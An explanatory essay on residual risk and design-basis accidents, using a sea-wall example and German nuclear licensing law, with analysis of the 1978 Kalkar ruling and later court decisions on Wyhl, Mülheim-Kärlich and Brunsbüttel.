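# Residual risk and accidents beyond the design basis: when may a danger be left out of the plan?

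## What are residual risk and a design basis?

Residual risk is the possibility of harm that remains after the people responsible for a technology have taken every required precaution. A design basis is the set of events and loads that an installation must withstand without unacceptable release or damage. Residual risk is mostly a legal term, while design basis is mostly used in engineering. Both terms owe much of their present meaning to nuclear power, but they can be explained with the simpler example of a sea wall.

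Suppose a coastal town wants protection against tsunamis. Its engineers study the historical record and estimate that a wave higher than six metres will arrive about once in a thousand years. The expected number of events per year above a given size is called the exceedance frequency, which here is 0.001. The town council chooses six metres, and the engineers design a wall that can hold back a six-metre wave without cracking or sliding. That wave, with the forces it exerts, is the wall's design basis. A nine-metre wave is beyond the design basis. So is a drifting cargo ship hitting the wall, if the engineers planned only for waves, because "beyond the design basis" covers different kinds of events as well as larger ones.

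A wave beyond the design basis need not bring disaster. Engineers usually build in some margin, and a wall designed for six metres may still take most of the force out of a slightly higher wave. The damage depends largely on what is behind the wall. If the town's only pumps are in a cellar, a few centimetres of overflow may do nearly as much harm as a few metres. Engineers call such a sudden jump in consequences a cliff edge effect. Suzuki (2026) recounts in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that seawater came over the sea wall at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 and flooded the underground switchboard and emergency diesel generator.

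The town's residual risk is the possibility of harm that remains once it has built the wall and met every other legal requirement. In this example, most of it comes from waves higher than the wall. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one wave over six metres in fifty years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. If a hundred towns on widely separated coasts build to the same standard, the chance that water comes over at least one of their walls in those fifty years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. An event that each council can fairly call unlikely is therefore almost certain to happen somewhere in the country. In the 1981 lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the German jurist Marburger openly acknowledged that whoever sets a safety standard short of absolute safety accepts the statistically certain death of a large number of people.

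The residual risk also includes failures well within the design basis. For example, the wall might contain a flaw that no inspection could have found, and give way to a four-metre wave. The residual risk can change even if the design basis stays the same. If the law requires the town to sound an alarm and keep evacuation routes clear, fewer people drown in a nine-metre wave, though the wall is no higher.

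The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines a design basis as the conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, by established criteria, so that a facility can withstand them "without exceeding authorized limits". A facility can therefore be damaged by an event and still count as having withstood it. The entry *design basis accident* (2014) in Electropedia, the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, likewise requires only that fuel damage and radioactive release stay within authorised limits, which permits some of both.

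### Danger, precaution and residual risk in German law

When considering questions such as how much protection the town's inhabitants can demand, German lawyers sort possible harms into three classes: danger that the state must avert, risk that calls for precaution, and residual risk. Lawrence (1989) sets out these classes in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, a study of nuclear power and constitutional rights.

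Danger (*Gefahr*) is a concept from police law. Wallenfels (2023), in *Gefahr und allgemeines Lebensrisiko*, gives the usual definition: a situation that, if events take their course, will with sufficient probability and in the foreseeable future harm something the law protects, such as life or property. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability needed. Marburger describes technical risk as the probability of harm (p) multiplied by its extent (D), which can be written as R = p × D. A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of ten thousand deaths are then equal risks, each with 0.1 expected deaths. For a technology that could kill very many people, even a remote possibility may count as danger.

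The formula ranks risks but does not fix the point where danger begins. Marburger asked whether that point lies at a probability of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ per plant per year, and answered that no calculation can settle this because it requires a value judgement. Wallenfels argues that the sliding scale is incomplete even as a guide to that judgement. Germans tolerate fireworks on New Year's Eve and broken bottles at street carnivals although injuries are almost certain, while their law treats comparable threats to life and limb more strictly elsewhere. Other considerations must matter too, such as the benefit that comes with a risk. A city tree may drop a branch on someone, but it also makes the street more pleasant.

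Precaution against risk (*Risikovorsorge*) starts below the threshold of danger. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows a licence for a nuclear plant only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology requires. For years most courts and officials read this as only a duty to avert danger in the police-law sense. Roller (2002), in *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums*, a legal opinion for the federal environment ministry, credits the jurists Breuer and Bender with introducing a wider reading. Breuer argued in 1978 that the duty extends to harm that nobody need expect by the standards of practical reason, provided that further safeguards are technically and economically feasible. The state must avert danger unconditionally, but on Breuer's account precaution must be proportionate to its benefit.

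Whatever is left is residual risk (*Restrisiko*), which the state may tolerate. Lawrence describes residual risks as real but extremely improbable or unknown, and reports the prevailing view that every citizen has to bear them as a "socially adequate" burden of living in society. The Federal Constitutional Court took this view in its 1978 Kalkar ruling on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor, drawing the line at a threshold of practical reason. Lawrence was unhappy with the label. Calling a risk socially adequate presupposes that it is acceptable, and the label is no substitute for a constitutional argument.

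In the sea-wall town, a harbour front that floods every other winter is a danger. Nobody seriously expects a nine-metre wave, but a siren would help against one at modest cost, so it calls for precaution. A thirty-metre wave from an asteroid strike in the open ocean would probably count as residual risk.

Bender would not have classed the asteroid as a residual risk so readily. If experts know that a sequence of events would lead to severe damage, Bender treats it as a danger, however small its probability. On this view, the state may accept a residual risk only where people have exhausted the available knowledge and still cannot tell whether the sequence is possible. A known but very improbable accident can therefore count as residual risk for Breuer but not for Bender.

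### Four reasons for leaving a scenario out

Breuer and Bender disagree, in effect, about what counts as a good reason for setting a scenario aside. There are at least four possible reasons, and the phrase "beyond the design basis" doesn't indicate which one applies.

Perhaps nobody thought of the danger. The town's engineers studied offshore earthquakes but never considered that a hillside across the bay could slide into the water and raise a wave. Nobody had estimated the probability of this scenario, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped the town. A wider search for hazards might have helped, as might protection that works whatever the cause of the wave. Bender's open cases are similar, but in those cases someone has asked the question and found that science cannot answer it.

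In other cases, the engineers did consider the scenario and judged it too improbable. This is the standard case, and the nine-metre wave is an example. The judgement rests on an estimated frequency, which may be wrong, for instance because the records cover three centuries and the estimate concerns ten. But the arrival of the wave does not by itself prove a mistake. If the frequency is one in a thousand years, water will come over the wall in about one town in twenty within fifty years, even if every engineer calculated correctly.

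Judging a scenario impossible is a much stronger claim than judging it unlikely. If geologists conclude that the nearest fault is too short to cause an earthquake that could raise nine metres of water, a single such earthquake on that fault would prove them wrong. Nuclear engineers use the term "practical elimination" both for showing that an accident sequence is physically impossible and for showing with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Anyone who reads that a designer has "practically eliminated" an accident still has to find out which of the two the designer showed.

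Cost is a different kind of reason for leaving a danger out of the plan. The council may believe everything its engineers say about the nine-metre wave and still decline to build a nine-metre wall because it would use up the hospital's budget. If the wave comes, that won't show the council was mistaken about the danger, since it never denied that the wave might come. The survivors can dispute whether the trade-off was fair and whether the people who lived behind the wall had any say in it.

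Marburger thought cost should sometimes influence the required level of safety, although lawyers and judges often insist that it must not. If cost played no part, almost any safety standard could be improved further, so a duty limited only by human knowledge would hardly end at all. An economy's resources are also finite, and safety demands that shut down something indispensable, such as the energy supply, can endanger what they were meant to protect. Marburger accepted that cost is irrelevant where danger is clear, and that safety takes precedence in cases of doubt. But in the grey zone between danger and risk, Marburger thought the duty should end once the probability of harm is sufficiently small and the extra safety would be out of proportion to the effort.

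I find nothing in that to object to as a description of how

 councils decide, the town's engineer might reply, but it makes the files hard to read afterwards. When improbability and cost count together, a council that finds the wall too expensive has some reason to call the wave improbable, and a later reader may be unable to tell which consideration decided the matter.

### What citizens must tolerate and what builders must withstand

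The legal line determines which risks citizens have to live with, while the engineering line determines which events a builder has to design for. German licensing authorities long treated the two as one. According to Roller, they regarded only the design basis accidents as dangers that an applicant had to control to get a licence. They thought aircraft crashes, for example, were too improbable to qualify, and considered them, if at all, under their general discretion to refuse a licence.

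Meanwhile, engineers were building protection against some of these events. The reactor-safety organisation GRS, which wrote the technical half of the volume containing Roller's opinion, reports that in the 1970s Germany's Reactor Safety Commission classed aircraft crashes and the blast from chemical explosions as too rare to be design basis accidents, but still called for protection against both.

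Roller argues that the statute itself demands such protection. In a later case, on the planned Wyhl plant, the Federal Administrative Court extended the duty of precaution to harms that scientists can neither confirm nor rule out. Roller reasons that the duty therefore covers what officials used to handle at their discretion, and that events beyond the design basis fall under it. Against this view, some hold that the authority may ask for such measures but does not have to, and others hold that operators take them voluntarily.

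International standards have also extended what engineers must plan for. IAEA's 2024 safety guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, deals with the requirement that new plants withstand, without unacceptable radiological consequences, accidents that are more severe than the design basis accidents or involve additional failures. The accidents selected for this purpose are called design extension conditions. A modern reactor can therefore have equipment and procedures for an accident beyond its design basis.

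The two lines also differ in form. A statute can refer to the state of science and technology, but that phrase is not specific enough to build from. Marburger gives the example of an engineer who has to check the strength of a concrete ceiling and learns little from hearing that it complies with the recognised rules. The engineer needs to know the thickness, the mix and the arrangement of the steel. Expert committees supply most such figures, and so decide much of what citizens have to tolerate in practice.

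The design basis and the limit of residual risk can move further apart over time. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the required precaution grows with scientific knowledge, and the Constitutional Court held that the authority must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build what is necessary according to the latest science. But a finished six-metre wall stays the same height. If geologists find traces of a nine-metre wave twenty years later, the wall will still meet its design basis, but the town will have to reconsider whether its inhabitants must accept the remaining risk.

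## What did the Kalkar ruling decide, and does its reasoning hold?

The Kalkar case began when a farmer objected to a building permit for SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder reactor. The West German government was sponsoring the project in the early 1970s and planned to build it at Kalkar, a small town on the lower Rhine. A fast breeder turns the common form of uranium into plutonium while it runs and can in principle make more fuel than it uses. Ordinary reactors run mainly on a form that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so the breeder promised a very long supply of energy. It also meant handling large amounts of plutonium, which can be used to make bombs.

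The licensing authorities granted the first partial construction permit on 18 December 1972. According to the statement of facts in the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit. A local administrative court dismissed the suit, finding no violation of the farmer's rights to life and personality. On appeal, the judges of the Higher Administrative Court in Münster thought that parliament had to set more concrete criteria for breeders than those in the Atomic Energy Act, because of how plutonium could affect public safety and civil rights. A German administrative court cannot itself set aside a federal statute it considers unconstitutional, so in August 1977 the Münster judges referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

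The constitutional judges had to decide whether the Act, and above all its section 7 on licences, was a sufficient legal basis for licensing SNR-300. That question was narrower than the public dispute, since they did not have to decide whether the plant was safe. On 8 August 1978 they ruled that the Act was a sufficient basis.

Builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s, but it never operated. According to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, a summary for law students, the project had met every licensing requirement until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia then withheld the remaining permission, and the federal government ordered it to proceed. In 1990 the Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government could give such orders. The federal government and its industrial partners still gave up the project in March 1991,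 after spending about seven billion marks, and a Dutch businessman later turned the site into an amusement park.

### What the court held

The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted the Münster judges' principle that the legislature must take the essential decisions itself, especially where they touch basic rights, but it rejected their conclusion. Whether to use nuclear energy at all is one of those decisions, and the court found that Parliament had taken it by passing the Atomic Energy Act in 1959. Section 7 of the Act covers installations for the production or fission of nuclear fuel, and the court counted breeders among them. The court held that Parliament did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks of this particular kind of reactor, and that it would bear the political responsibility in any case.

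The court, however, let parliament say very little about how safe a plant has to be. The Act demands the precautions that the state of science and technology requires, without specifying them. The court compared this wording with two weaker formulas in German safety law. If a statute refers to the "generally recognised rules" of technology, officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, but majority opinion lags behind new developments. If it refers to the "state of the art", the law can require a safeguard before most engineers have adopted it, but officials and judges find it harder to establish the facts. By adding science, parliament tied the duty to the latest research as well. The court called this a dynamic protection of basic rights and thought that rigid rules, even if they were possible, would be a step backwards for safety.

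There is some tension between these two holdings. If nuclear power is so important that only parliament may decide on it, one might expect parliament also to decide how much danger people living near a reactor must accept. The court acknowledged that officials and judges would have to fill a "regulatory deficit" left by the legislature. Marburger took the objection seriously and recalled the jurist Hedemann's warning, almost fifty years earlier, against a "flight into general clauses". Such clauses had multiplied in technical safety law, where relying on them could look like a flight from political responsibility. The court's defence is practical, and it holds for technical details. If parliament had fixed the thickness of a steel vessel in 1959, it would have protected people with the metallurgy of 1959. That is a reason to let engineers set standards for steel, but less clearly a reason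 to let them decide how many deaths, at what probability, a society should accept.

On probability, the court said that the accident risk accepted in a licence must be as low as possible, and must be lower the graver the type and consequences of the harm. Under the first requirement, an operator must keep improving the plant as long as any improvement is available. Under the second, the operator must reduce the risk to a certain level, which is lower the greater the possible harm, and may then stop. The court did not say how much lower. If an accident could kill ten times as many people, making it ten times less likely would keep the expected number of deaths constant. Someone who thinks that losing a whole region is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over many years would want a larger reduction.

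Finally, the court declined to overrule the politicians' guess about whether breeder technology would prove useful or harmful, because nobody could know in 1978 and it saw no legal criteria by which judges could do so. SNR-300 was only a prototype, and the government did not expect to decide on large-scale use of breeders before the 1990s. But the court put parliament under a continuing duty, since the constitution may oblige it to reconsider the original decision if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. All organs of the state must also try to recognise dangers in time.

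Murswiek (1985), in *Die staatliche Verantwortung für die Risiken der Technik* (the state's responsibility for the risks of technology), doubted that a state can always wait and correct itself later. The Münster judges had feared that an economy running on plutonium would need surveillance so intense that civil liberties might not survive it. The Constitutional Court answered that section 7 did not mean accepting such surveillance, since it gave nobody the power to carry it out. If the court meant this as a guarantee, Murswiek wrote, it was dangerously naive. Once plutonium is in circulation, the state has to keep it out of the wrong hands, and if that requires intrusive policing, the state will claim the necessary powers or create them. Whoever creates a great danger can later justify severe restrictions as necessary. Murswiek left open whether the fears about plutonium were correct, but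 argued that a responsible legislature examines such consequences before the plant exists, and also weighs what the country would lose by doing without it.

Lawrence similarly observed that in long-term planning generally, the chance of changing course shrinks as the investment grows. Kalkar does not fit this pattern neatly, because politicians did abandon the finished plant, though it took Chernobyl and an obstinate state government to make them do so. The Bundestag, which the court had charged with reconsidering the project, had done so in 1982 and let it continue.

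### From the limits of knowledge to a burden for everyone

The passage that made the ruling famous is short, and only part of the answer to the Münster judges. It stands on pages 140 to 143 of the official report. Taken apart, the argument runs as follows:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect life and health. Where the possible harm is as grave as in a nuclear accident, even a remote probability of it is enough to trigger this duty.
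2. Estimates of future harm rest on experience, and knowledge from experience is never certain. It is an approximation that any new experience may correct.
3. To demand a law that rules out every such threat with absolute certainty would therefore be to misjudge the limits of human knowledge. It would also ban almost every technology that needs the state's permission.
4. In ordering society, people must make do with assessments based on practical reason.
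5. The Atomic Energy Act satisfies this standard, because it permits a licence only if, by the state of science and technology, it appears practically excluded that such damage will occur.
6. Uncertainties beyond this threshold of practical reason have their cause in the limits of human knowledge, and are inescapable.
7. To that extent all citizens must bear them as socially adequate burdens.

Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court but not a member of the chamber that decided Kalkar, discussed the passage in a May 1981 lecture, which opens *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981). He concluded that citizens are entitled to have the state keep risks to a minimum, but have no basic right to a life without risk. He also noted that the court had expressly left open where the duty to protect ends, and had done little to clarify the terms danger, precaution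 and residual risk, probably because it did not want to.

The claim that all knowledge from experience is provisional is hard to dispute. The court calls the best available knowledge the "latest state of unrefuted possible error", a phrase Marburger quotes with approval. An engineer who has tested a valve ten thousand times still cannot prove that it will open the next time, and the same uncertainty applies to a garden ladder and a fast breeder reactor. Certainty therefore cannot be the standard for safety, but this doesn't show that any particular lower standard is good enough. To justify one, a court needs something besides the theory of knowledge, and the Kalkar ruling relies on practical reason.

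### Could anyone have escaped the risk?

The word "inescapable" is the weakest point in the passage. Human knowledge was no less limited in 1991 than in 1972, yet Germany avoided the risk of SNR-300 in 1991 by abandoning the reactor before it ever operated. It could have done so in 1972 at much lower cost.

The court perhaps meant that the uncertainty is inescapable once a country has decided to use reactors. This is true, but it makes the conclusion depend on a decision that the farmer was contesting. Similarly, a neighbour who decides to keep a tiger may be right that no fence is absolutely safe, but the other neighbours can still object to his keeping a tiger.

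Marburger offers a stronger defence, arguing that technology has become the material basis of modern life and that a return to pre-industrial production would bring unimaginable catastrophes. A right to complete freedom from risk would therefore contradict the conditions on which everyone depends, so the law can only steer risk, not forbid it. Marburger adds that the constitution itself is open to technology and industry, since it gives the federation powers to legislate on them.

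A defender of the court might say that its reasoning seems right as an answer to somebody who wants the law to forbid all technical risk. But few farmers want that, and the plaintiff at Kalkar objected to one reactor. Marburger concedes that the law need not accept every new technology and is free to reject what would harm the common good. Marburger even holds that the state must not permit a new technology as long as nobody can sufficiently control its risks. It may be impossible to give up industrial society as a whole, but each of its machines has to be justified separately.

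The court's defenders can argue more convincingly that doing without a reactor is also dangerous, since the electricity has to come from somewhere and coal mining and coal smoke kill people too. Marburger, with the energy supply in mind, wanted any assessment to include the risk of giving up the technology. Murswiek likewise held that acting responsibly includes considering the risks of avoiding risk. If every available option is dangerous, some danger is inescapable, but the options then have to be compared, and the court did not do so in this passage. The comparison would have been hard to make for SNR-300, because it was a prototype meant to show whether breeders were worth having, and the country's electricity supply did not depend on it.

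So the limits of knowledge do not by themselves oblige anyone to live beside a breeder reactor. If people near Kalkar had such an obligation, it came from an elected parliament's decision that the benefits of nuclear energy were worth its dangers. The court had said as much in its first holding. On this reading, "socially adequate" means roughly that a legitimate authority has decided for everybody, as with taxes. People can dispute the decision without disputing the authority. The passage on residual risk makes the burden sound more like a natural hazard than the result of a decision.

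Even a legitimate decision can distribute its burdens badly. The court spoke of all citizens, but a farmer within a mile of the reactor bears much more of the risk than someone in Munich. Marburger noted that each person's total exposure to technical risk depends on occupation, home and habits. Benda thought that nuclear waste disposal might be where nuclear risks really do differ from conventional ones, since they reach later generations who had no part in the decision. He cited the jurist Hasso Hofmann, who held that the state may not endanger later generations more than the constitution allows it to endanger the living and their immediate successors.

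Lawrence's complaint about the words "socially adequate" becomes more specific when applied to basic rights. German constitutional law recognises only a closed list of ways to restrict such a right. Lawyers must therefore either say which item on the list permits residual risk to restrict the right to life and physical integrity, or explain why exposure to a possible fatal accident does not restrict that right at all. Lawrence examines several candidates, including the ideas that every basic right has unwritten inherent limits and that parliament helps to shape what the right contains. Another is a constitutional provision that gives the federation power to legislate on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, from which some lawyers inferred that the constitution had also accepted the dangers of nuclear energy. The provision is thin support for that inference, since it concerns which parliament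 may legislate.

### The accident that everybody had thought of

The court's reasoning also leaves a gap between uncertainty and improbability. The court attributed residual risk to the limits of human knowledge, which covers accidents nobody has imagined and accidents that scientists cannot yet confirm or rule out as possible. Most of the accidents in the German nuclear disputes of the 1970s were of neither kind. Engineers had named them, described how they would unfold and in some cases designed equipment against them.

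The best example is a burst reactor vessel. In a pressurised-water reactor, the fuel sits in a thick steel vessel full of very hot water under high pressure. If the vessel tears open suddenly, the emergency cooling may be useless, and fragments may break through the building meant to contain the radioactivity. Manufacturers and licensing authorities relied on good steel, careful welding and regular inspection, and considered a sudden burst too improbable to require a further barrier.

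On 14 March 1977 the Administrative Court in Freiburg disagreed and overturned the first construction permit for a plant at Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine. The plans did not provide for a burst shield, a massive structure around the reactor vessel to contain the fragments if it burst. Since a burst could cause a national catastrophe, the judges did not think a low probability excused the operator from guarding against it. In the same month an administrative court in Würzburg came to the opposite conclusion about the plant at Grafenrheinfeld. Higher courts later reversed the Freiburg judgment, but the Wyhl plant was never built.

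Opponents of nuclear power were delighted with the Freiburg judges. *wehrt euch leistet widerstand*, a text from the civil-rights association Humanistische Union, argues from the right to life that nobody may include a risk to uninvolved people's lives in a calculation, and that such a risk has to be ruled out. It adds that calculated dangers become real at some point, usually sooner than calculated.

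Defenders of the licences replied that danger in the legal sense requires more than a remote possibility, which excludes purely theoretical sequences of events that have never occurred and that ignore existing safeguards. Lawrence lists the Freiburg judgment under "absolute safety". If the Freiburg judges wanted that, the Kalkar ruling answered them seventeen months later by holding that no court can demand certainty.

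But requiring a burst shield does not mean demanding certainty, since the shield might fail too. The Freiburg judges required an additional barrier against a particular accident, which engineers understood well enough to design the barrier. The limits of human knowledge are therefore no reason to reject the requirement. Better objections are that the shield may cost more than it is worth, or make the vessel harder to inspect and so increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. A licensing authority that relies on these objections has to support them with cost figures and engineering drawings.

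Marburger, who had no sympathy for the idea of absolute safety, saw a gap in the Kalkar ruling. An event that nobody can exclude with certainty is possible, however improbable, and safety engineers have an old rule, drawn from experience, that what can happen eventually will. None of this lies beyond human understanding. Marburger concluded that one must not take the court literally, and that it must have meant to include proportionality between effort and benefit, even though its wording seems to leave cost out altogether.

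The wording can be defended a little further, because even the best-described accident involves some ignorance. When engineers put the chance of a burst at one in ten million per year, their estimate rests on tests on other vessels, assumptions about how cracks grow, and the hope that nobody has overlooked anything. But this ignorance is about how likely the accident is. It would be strange if doubts about a reassuring estimate reduced the operator's duty, when if anything they are a reason for the shield.

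The court's conclusion therefore goes further than its argument. The argument excuses the state for accidents that nobody could have foreseen with the best science of the day, but the conclusion also covers accidents that people foresaw, considered improbable and decided not to guard against. For those accidents, Marburger's justification is the honest one. Unlike ignorance, it can be challenged by asking whether the money for protection would have been well spent.

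### Where does practical reason stop?

The court took the phrase "practical reason" from Breuer, whose article had appeared earlier in 1978, but the judges seem to have used it differently. Breuer uses the phrase to mark where danger in the strict sense ends, and the duty of precaution continues beyond that point. In the Kalkar ruling, anything beyond the threshold of practical reason is residual risk, which citizens have to bear. Lawrence discusses this difference in a separate section.

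Suppose an accident is too unlikely for anyone to expect, and a cheap additional valve would make it less likely still. Breuer would require the valve. The operator could leave it out on a strict reading of the court's threshold, but not on a more charitable one, since the court also spoke of the best possible averting of danger and precaution against risk, and a plant without a cheap and useful valve hardly meets that standard. The text permits both readings, so it does not settle whether the operator must install the valve.

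Benda found the formula almost self-evident for technical safety law, which has always had to consider what engineers can build and what it costs. For the same reason, Benda did not expect it to yield a sure boundary. Calling a risk acceptable by the standard of practical reason is a value judgement, and the phrase does not show which values went into it. Benda found that neither the Kalkar ruling nor the court's next nuclear decision directly addressed whether cost may count, but thought Breuer's and Marburger's proposals at least constitutionally defensible. Benda insisted, however, that cost must not decide the prior question of whether a precaution is scientifically necessary.

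Parliament could instead have set a numerical limit, for example that no reactor may have a severe accident more often than once in a million years, and everyone would have known where the line was. Marburger mentioned a range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per plant per year, and the difference matters over the lifetime of a country's plants. According to Lawrence, West Germany had nineteen nuclear plants at the end of 1985. If all nineteen ran for forty years, that would make 760 years of operation. The chance of at least one severe accident in that time would be about 1 in 130 at 10⁻⁵ per year and about 1 in 13,000 at 10⁻⁷.

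Opponents of numerical limits point out that officials cannot check such small figures against experience, and that the calculation leaves out whatever the analysts did not think of. Benda remarked that people generally treated technical risk analyses with reserve. These are good reasons for not letting a number decide alone. But outsiders can see a number and argue with it, while a finding of "practically excluded" may rest on the same figure, a worse one or none, without outsiders being able to tell which.

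Adding more plants also weakens a distinction the court drew. The court said that the Atomic Energy Act does not accept any residual damage from a nuclear plant, but only permits a licence even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. This makes sense for a single plant, because an authority that considers harm from that reactor practically excluded will very probably be right. With each further plant, however, it becomes more likely that at least one will cause harm. Yet the authorities examine each plant separately, so every licence may be sound without anyone having decided whether the total risk is acceptable. Lawrence reports the criticism that neither officials nor courts therefore monitored the growth of the total risk, while the nuclear share of West German electricity rose from about 9 per cent in 1975 to 36 per cent ten years later.

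### Who says that an accident is practically excluded?

The court read the Act as leaving the executive to determine the kind and extent of risk that people must accept. The judges thought officials were better equipped than legislators to assess risks and to adjust safety measures as knowledge changes. This is plausible for those two tasks, but officials rarely have the necessary expertise themselves, so expert committees end up making much of the decision.

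According to Marburger, the authorities must in principle consider an outsider's research results as much as the prevailing view. However, they need only consider secured knowledge, by which Marburger meant hypotheses that have survived experimental tests. Otherwise the strictest standard in German safety law would let in the most error. That worry is reasonable when somebody proposes an untested safety device, but less so when somebody warns of an untested danger, because nobody can confirm a hypothesis about a rare accident by experiment in time. If the same test applies to both, a scientist who suspects a fault in the plant has to prove it, and the authorities license the plant because nobody has done so.

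In theory the farmer could ask a judge to check, but judges found the technical disputes very hard, and some wanted to avoid deciding them. Benda pointed to a remark in the Kalkar ruling, where the court considered whether judges might ask only if the authority had stayed within the range of respectable scientific opinion. The Administrative Court in Schleswig went further in a case about the Brokdorf plant and declined to review the executive's risk assessment at all. Benda had some sympathy with judicial restraint, since judges are better at checking procedures than technical work. But they would need a procedure to check, so Parliament would have to lay down how the expert committees are composed, how they work and who supervises them. Until it did, Benda considered it unsatisfactory for judges to be bound by the committees' rules.

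Benda wanted the committees to represent the relevant expertise in a balanced way, including minority opinions. He did not want them to represent society as a broadcasting council does, which would make them a kind of second parliament without a mandate. Specialists who all trained in the same place may overlook the same danger, and a balanced committee would make that less likely. But it would not settle how much danger is acceptable, which Benda himself regarded as a question of value judgement as well as mathematics. Parliament had left that question to the officials, who took it to the specialists, and the Schleswig judges would not review the answer.

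## How have courts applied residual risk since 1978?

The Constitutional Court ruled on nuclear safety again on 20 December 1979, sixteen months after the Kalkar ruling. A woman who lived near the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, then under construction on the Rhine near Koblenz, feared that a serious accident there could kill her or damage her health. The administrative courts had refused to halt the work while they considered her suit. She objected, among other things, that the licensing authority had let the builders depart from their plans without a new licensing procedure.

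The Constitutional Court rejected her complaint but gave neighbours a new ground for suing. Winter (2013) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* that courts had previously seen public hearings as a way for objectors to help officials reach a better decision in the general interest. Objectors therefore had no right of their own to a correct procedure. The Constitutional Court held that the rules on participation also protect the people whose lives and health a plant may endanger. A neighbour could now challenge a licence because officials had broken those rules, provided there was a concrete possibility that they would otherwise have decided differently.

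Two judges, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, dissented and wanted stricter consequences for procedural errors. In a passage Winter quotes, they wrote that where the law gives no precise standard of safety, the administrative procedure has to produce "reasonable" decisions in each case. That is a sensible response to the vagueness of "practical reason", because even if nobody can say in advance which probability is low enough, officials can at least make sure that the public has seen the real plans and that somebody has answered the objections. A fair hearing can still end with a wrong estimate, for instance of the chance of an earthquake.

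Earthquakes did matter at Mülheim-Kärlich, where courts annulled two permits because of what Winter describes as procedural failures and disregard of the earthquake risk. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016), the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first construction permit, dated January 1975, in September 1988, and the plant shut down after thirteen months of operation. Officials issued a new permit, but the courts annulled that one too, with the final ruling in January 1998.

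By then the operator, RWE, was suing the state of Rhineland-Palatinate for damages. It eventually dropped the suit and its licence application in return for the right to generate 107.25 terawatt-hours at other nuclear plants. Winter calls the neighbours' success a Pyrrhic victory because closing one plant prolonged the life of others. People near Mülheim-Kärlich still benefited, but the settlement moved some of the residual risk to people near other reactors, who had taken no part in the case.

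### Wyhl: suspicions count, but officials weigh them

On 19 December 1985, the Federal Administrative Court upheld the licence for the plant at Wyhl. The Freiburg judges had demanded a burst shield around the reactor vessel, but the court agreed with the appeal court that they had exaggerated what safety required. It also gave an account of precaution that German courts still use.

Since the duty covers harms that science can neither confirm nor rule out, an authority may not wait until somebody has established a danger. The court spoke of a suspicion of danger and a "potential for concern" (*Besorgnispotential*). Suppose a metallurgist suspects that radiation makes a certain steel brittle faster than the tests indicate. Nobody has seen this happen, so police law would give officials little reason to act. Under the Wyhl decision, they must consider the suspicion even if it rests only on theory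 and calculation, and they may have to require a different steel or earlier inspections.

According to Winter, an operator must show that the plant meets the safety requirements to get a licence, and officials must consider dissenting scientific opinions as well as mainstream ones. The metallurgist therefore does not have to prove the fault before the authority looks into it.

A neighbour who goes to court is in a much weaker position. The Wyhl judges also held that a court may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with its own. A higher court was still citing this rule in February 2008 in a letter to people suing over the Biblis plant, according to their brief on the website of the physicians' organisation IPPNW. Judges ask whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology when it decided. They go by what was known on the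 date of the licence, so a neighbour cannot use a later discovery to overturn the licence. The authority can order improvements afterwards, but Winter points out that it may have to compensate the operator unless it can prove a significant danger, which is hard to do.

The Wyhl judges widened the duty of precaution and limited the courts' power to enforce it. There is a good reason for the limit, since judges are badly placed to settle a technical dispute about steel. But it leaves the decision about how to treat a suspected danger mainly to officials, who may already have approved several earlier stages of the same plant.

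### Can an accident leave the residual class?

For a time it seemed that the duty might end at the design basis. In a 1997 case about the Obrigheim plant, the Federal Administrative Court described accidents too improbable for the design basis as "hypothetical" and assigned them to residual risk. Since 1994 the Atomic Energy Act had required new plants to cope with some accidents beyond the design basis. The court read this requirement as a benefit to the public at large, which no individual neighbour could claim.

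After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the question of residual risk also arose for terrorism. In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a store for spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel reactor, on the lower Elbe. The operator could keep up to eighty casks there for forty years, in a hall with concrete walls 1.2 metres thick. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued because he feared that terrorists would crash an airliner into the hall or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

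The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed the suit in January 2007. It reasoned that terrorists target the state and the population as a whole, so the duty to guard against them serves the public and gives no individual resident a right to sue. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht 2008) overturned this judgment on 10 April 2008, reasoning that a person's own risk does not depend on how many others share it.

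The judges also refused to treat everything beyond the design basis as residual risk, and said they could not follow the 1997 judgment if it meant that. Under Wyhl, the law requires precaution even where there is only a potential for concern. They argued that it would be absurd to require this and yet leave clearly recognised accident scenarios to the authority's discretion. Regulators already required measures against some accidents beyond the design basis, and a risk that such measures can reduce is not an inescapable remainder. This argument closes much of the gap that the Kalkar reasoning had left for known accidents.

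A neighbour must still describe a course of events that exposes a gap in the protection, is too probable to count as residual risk and could cause more harm than the law allows. He cannot demand a particular safeguard, such as a thicker roof. The plaintiff in the Brunsbüttel case also could not rely on the radiation limits for design basis accidents. The court held that a terrorist attack is a different kind of event, because it depends on people whose behaviour is hard to predict and because protection against it requires police and security services as well as structural protection.

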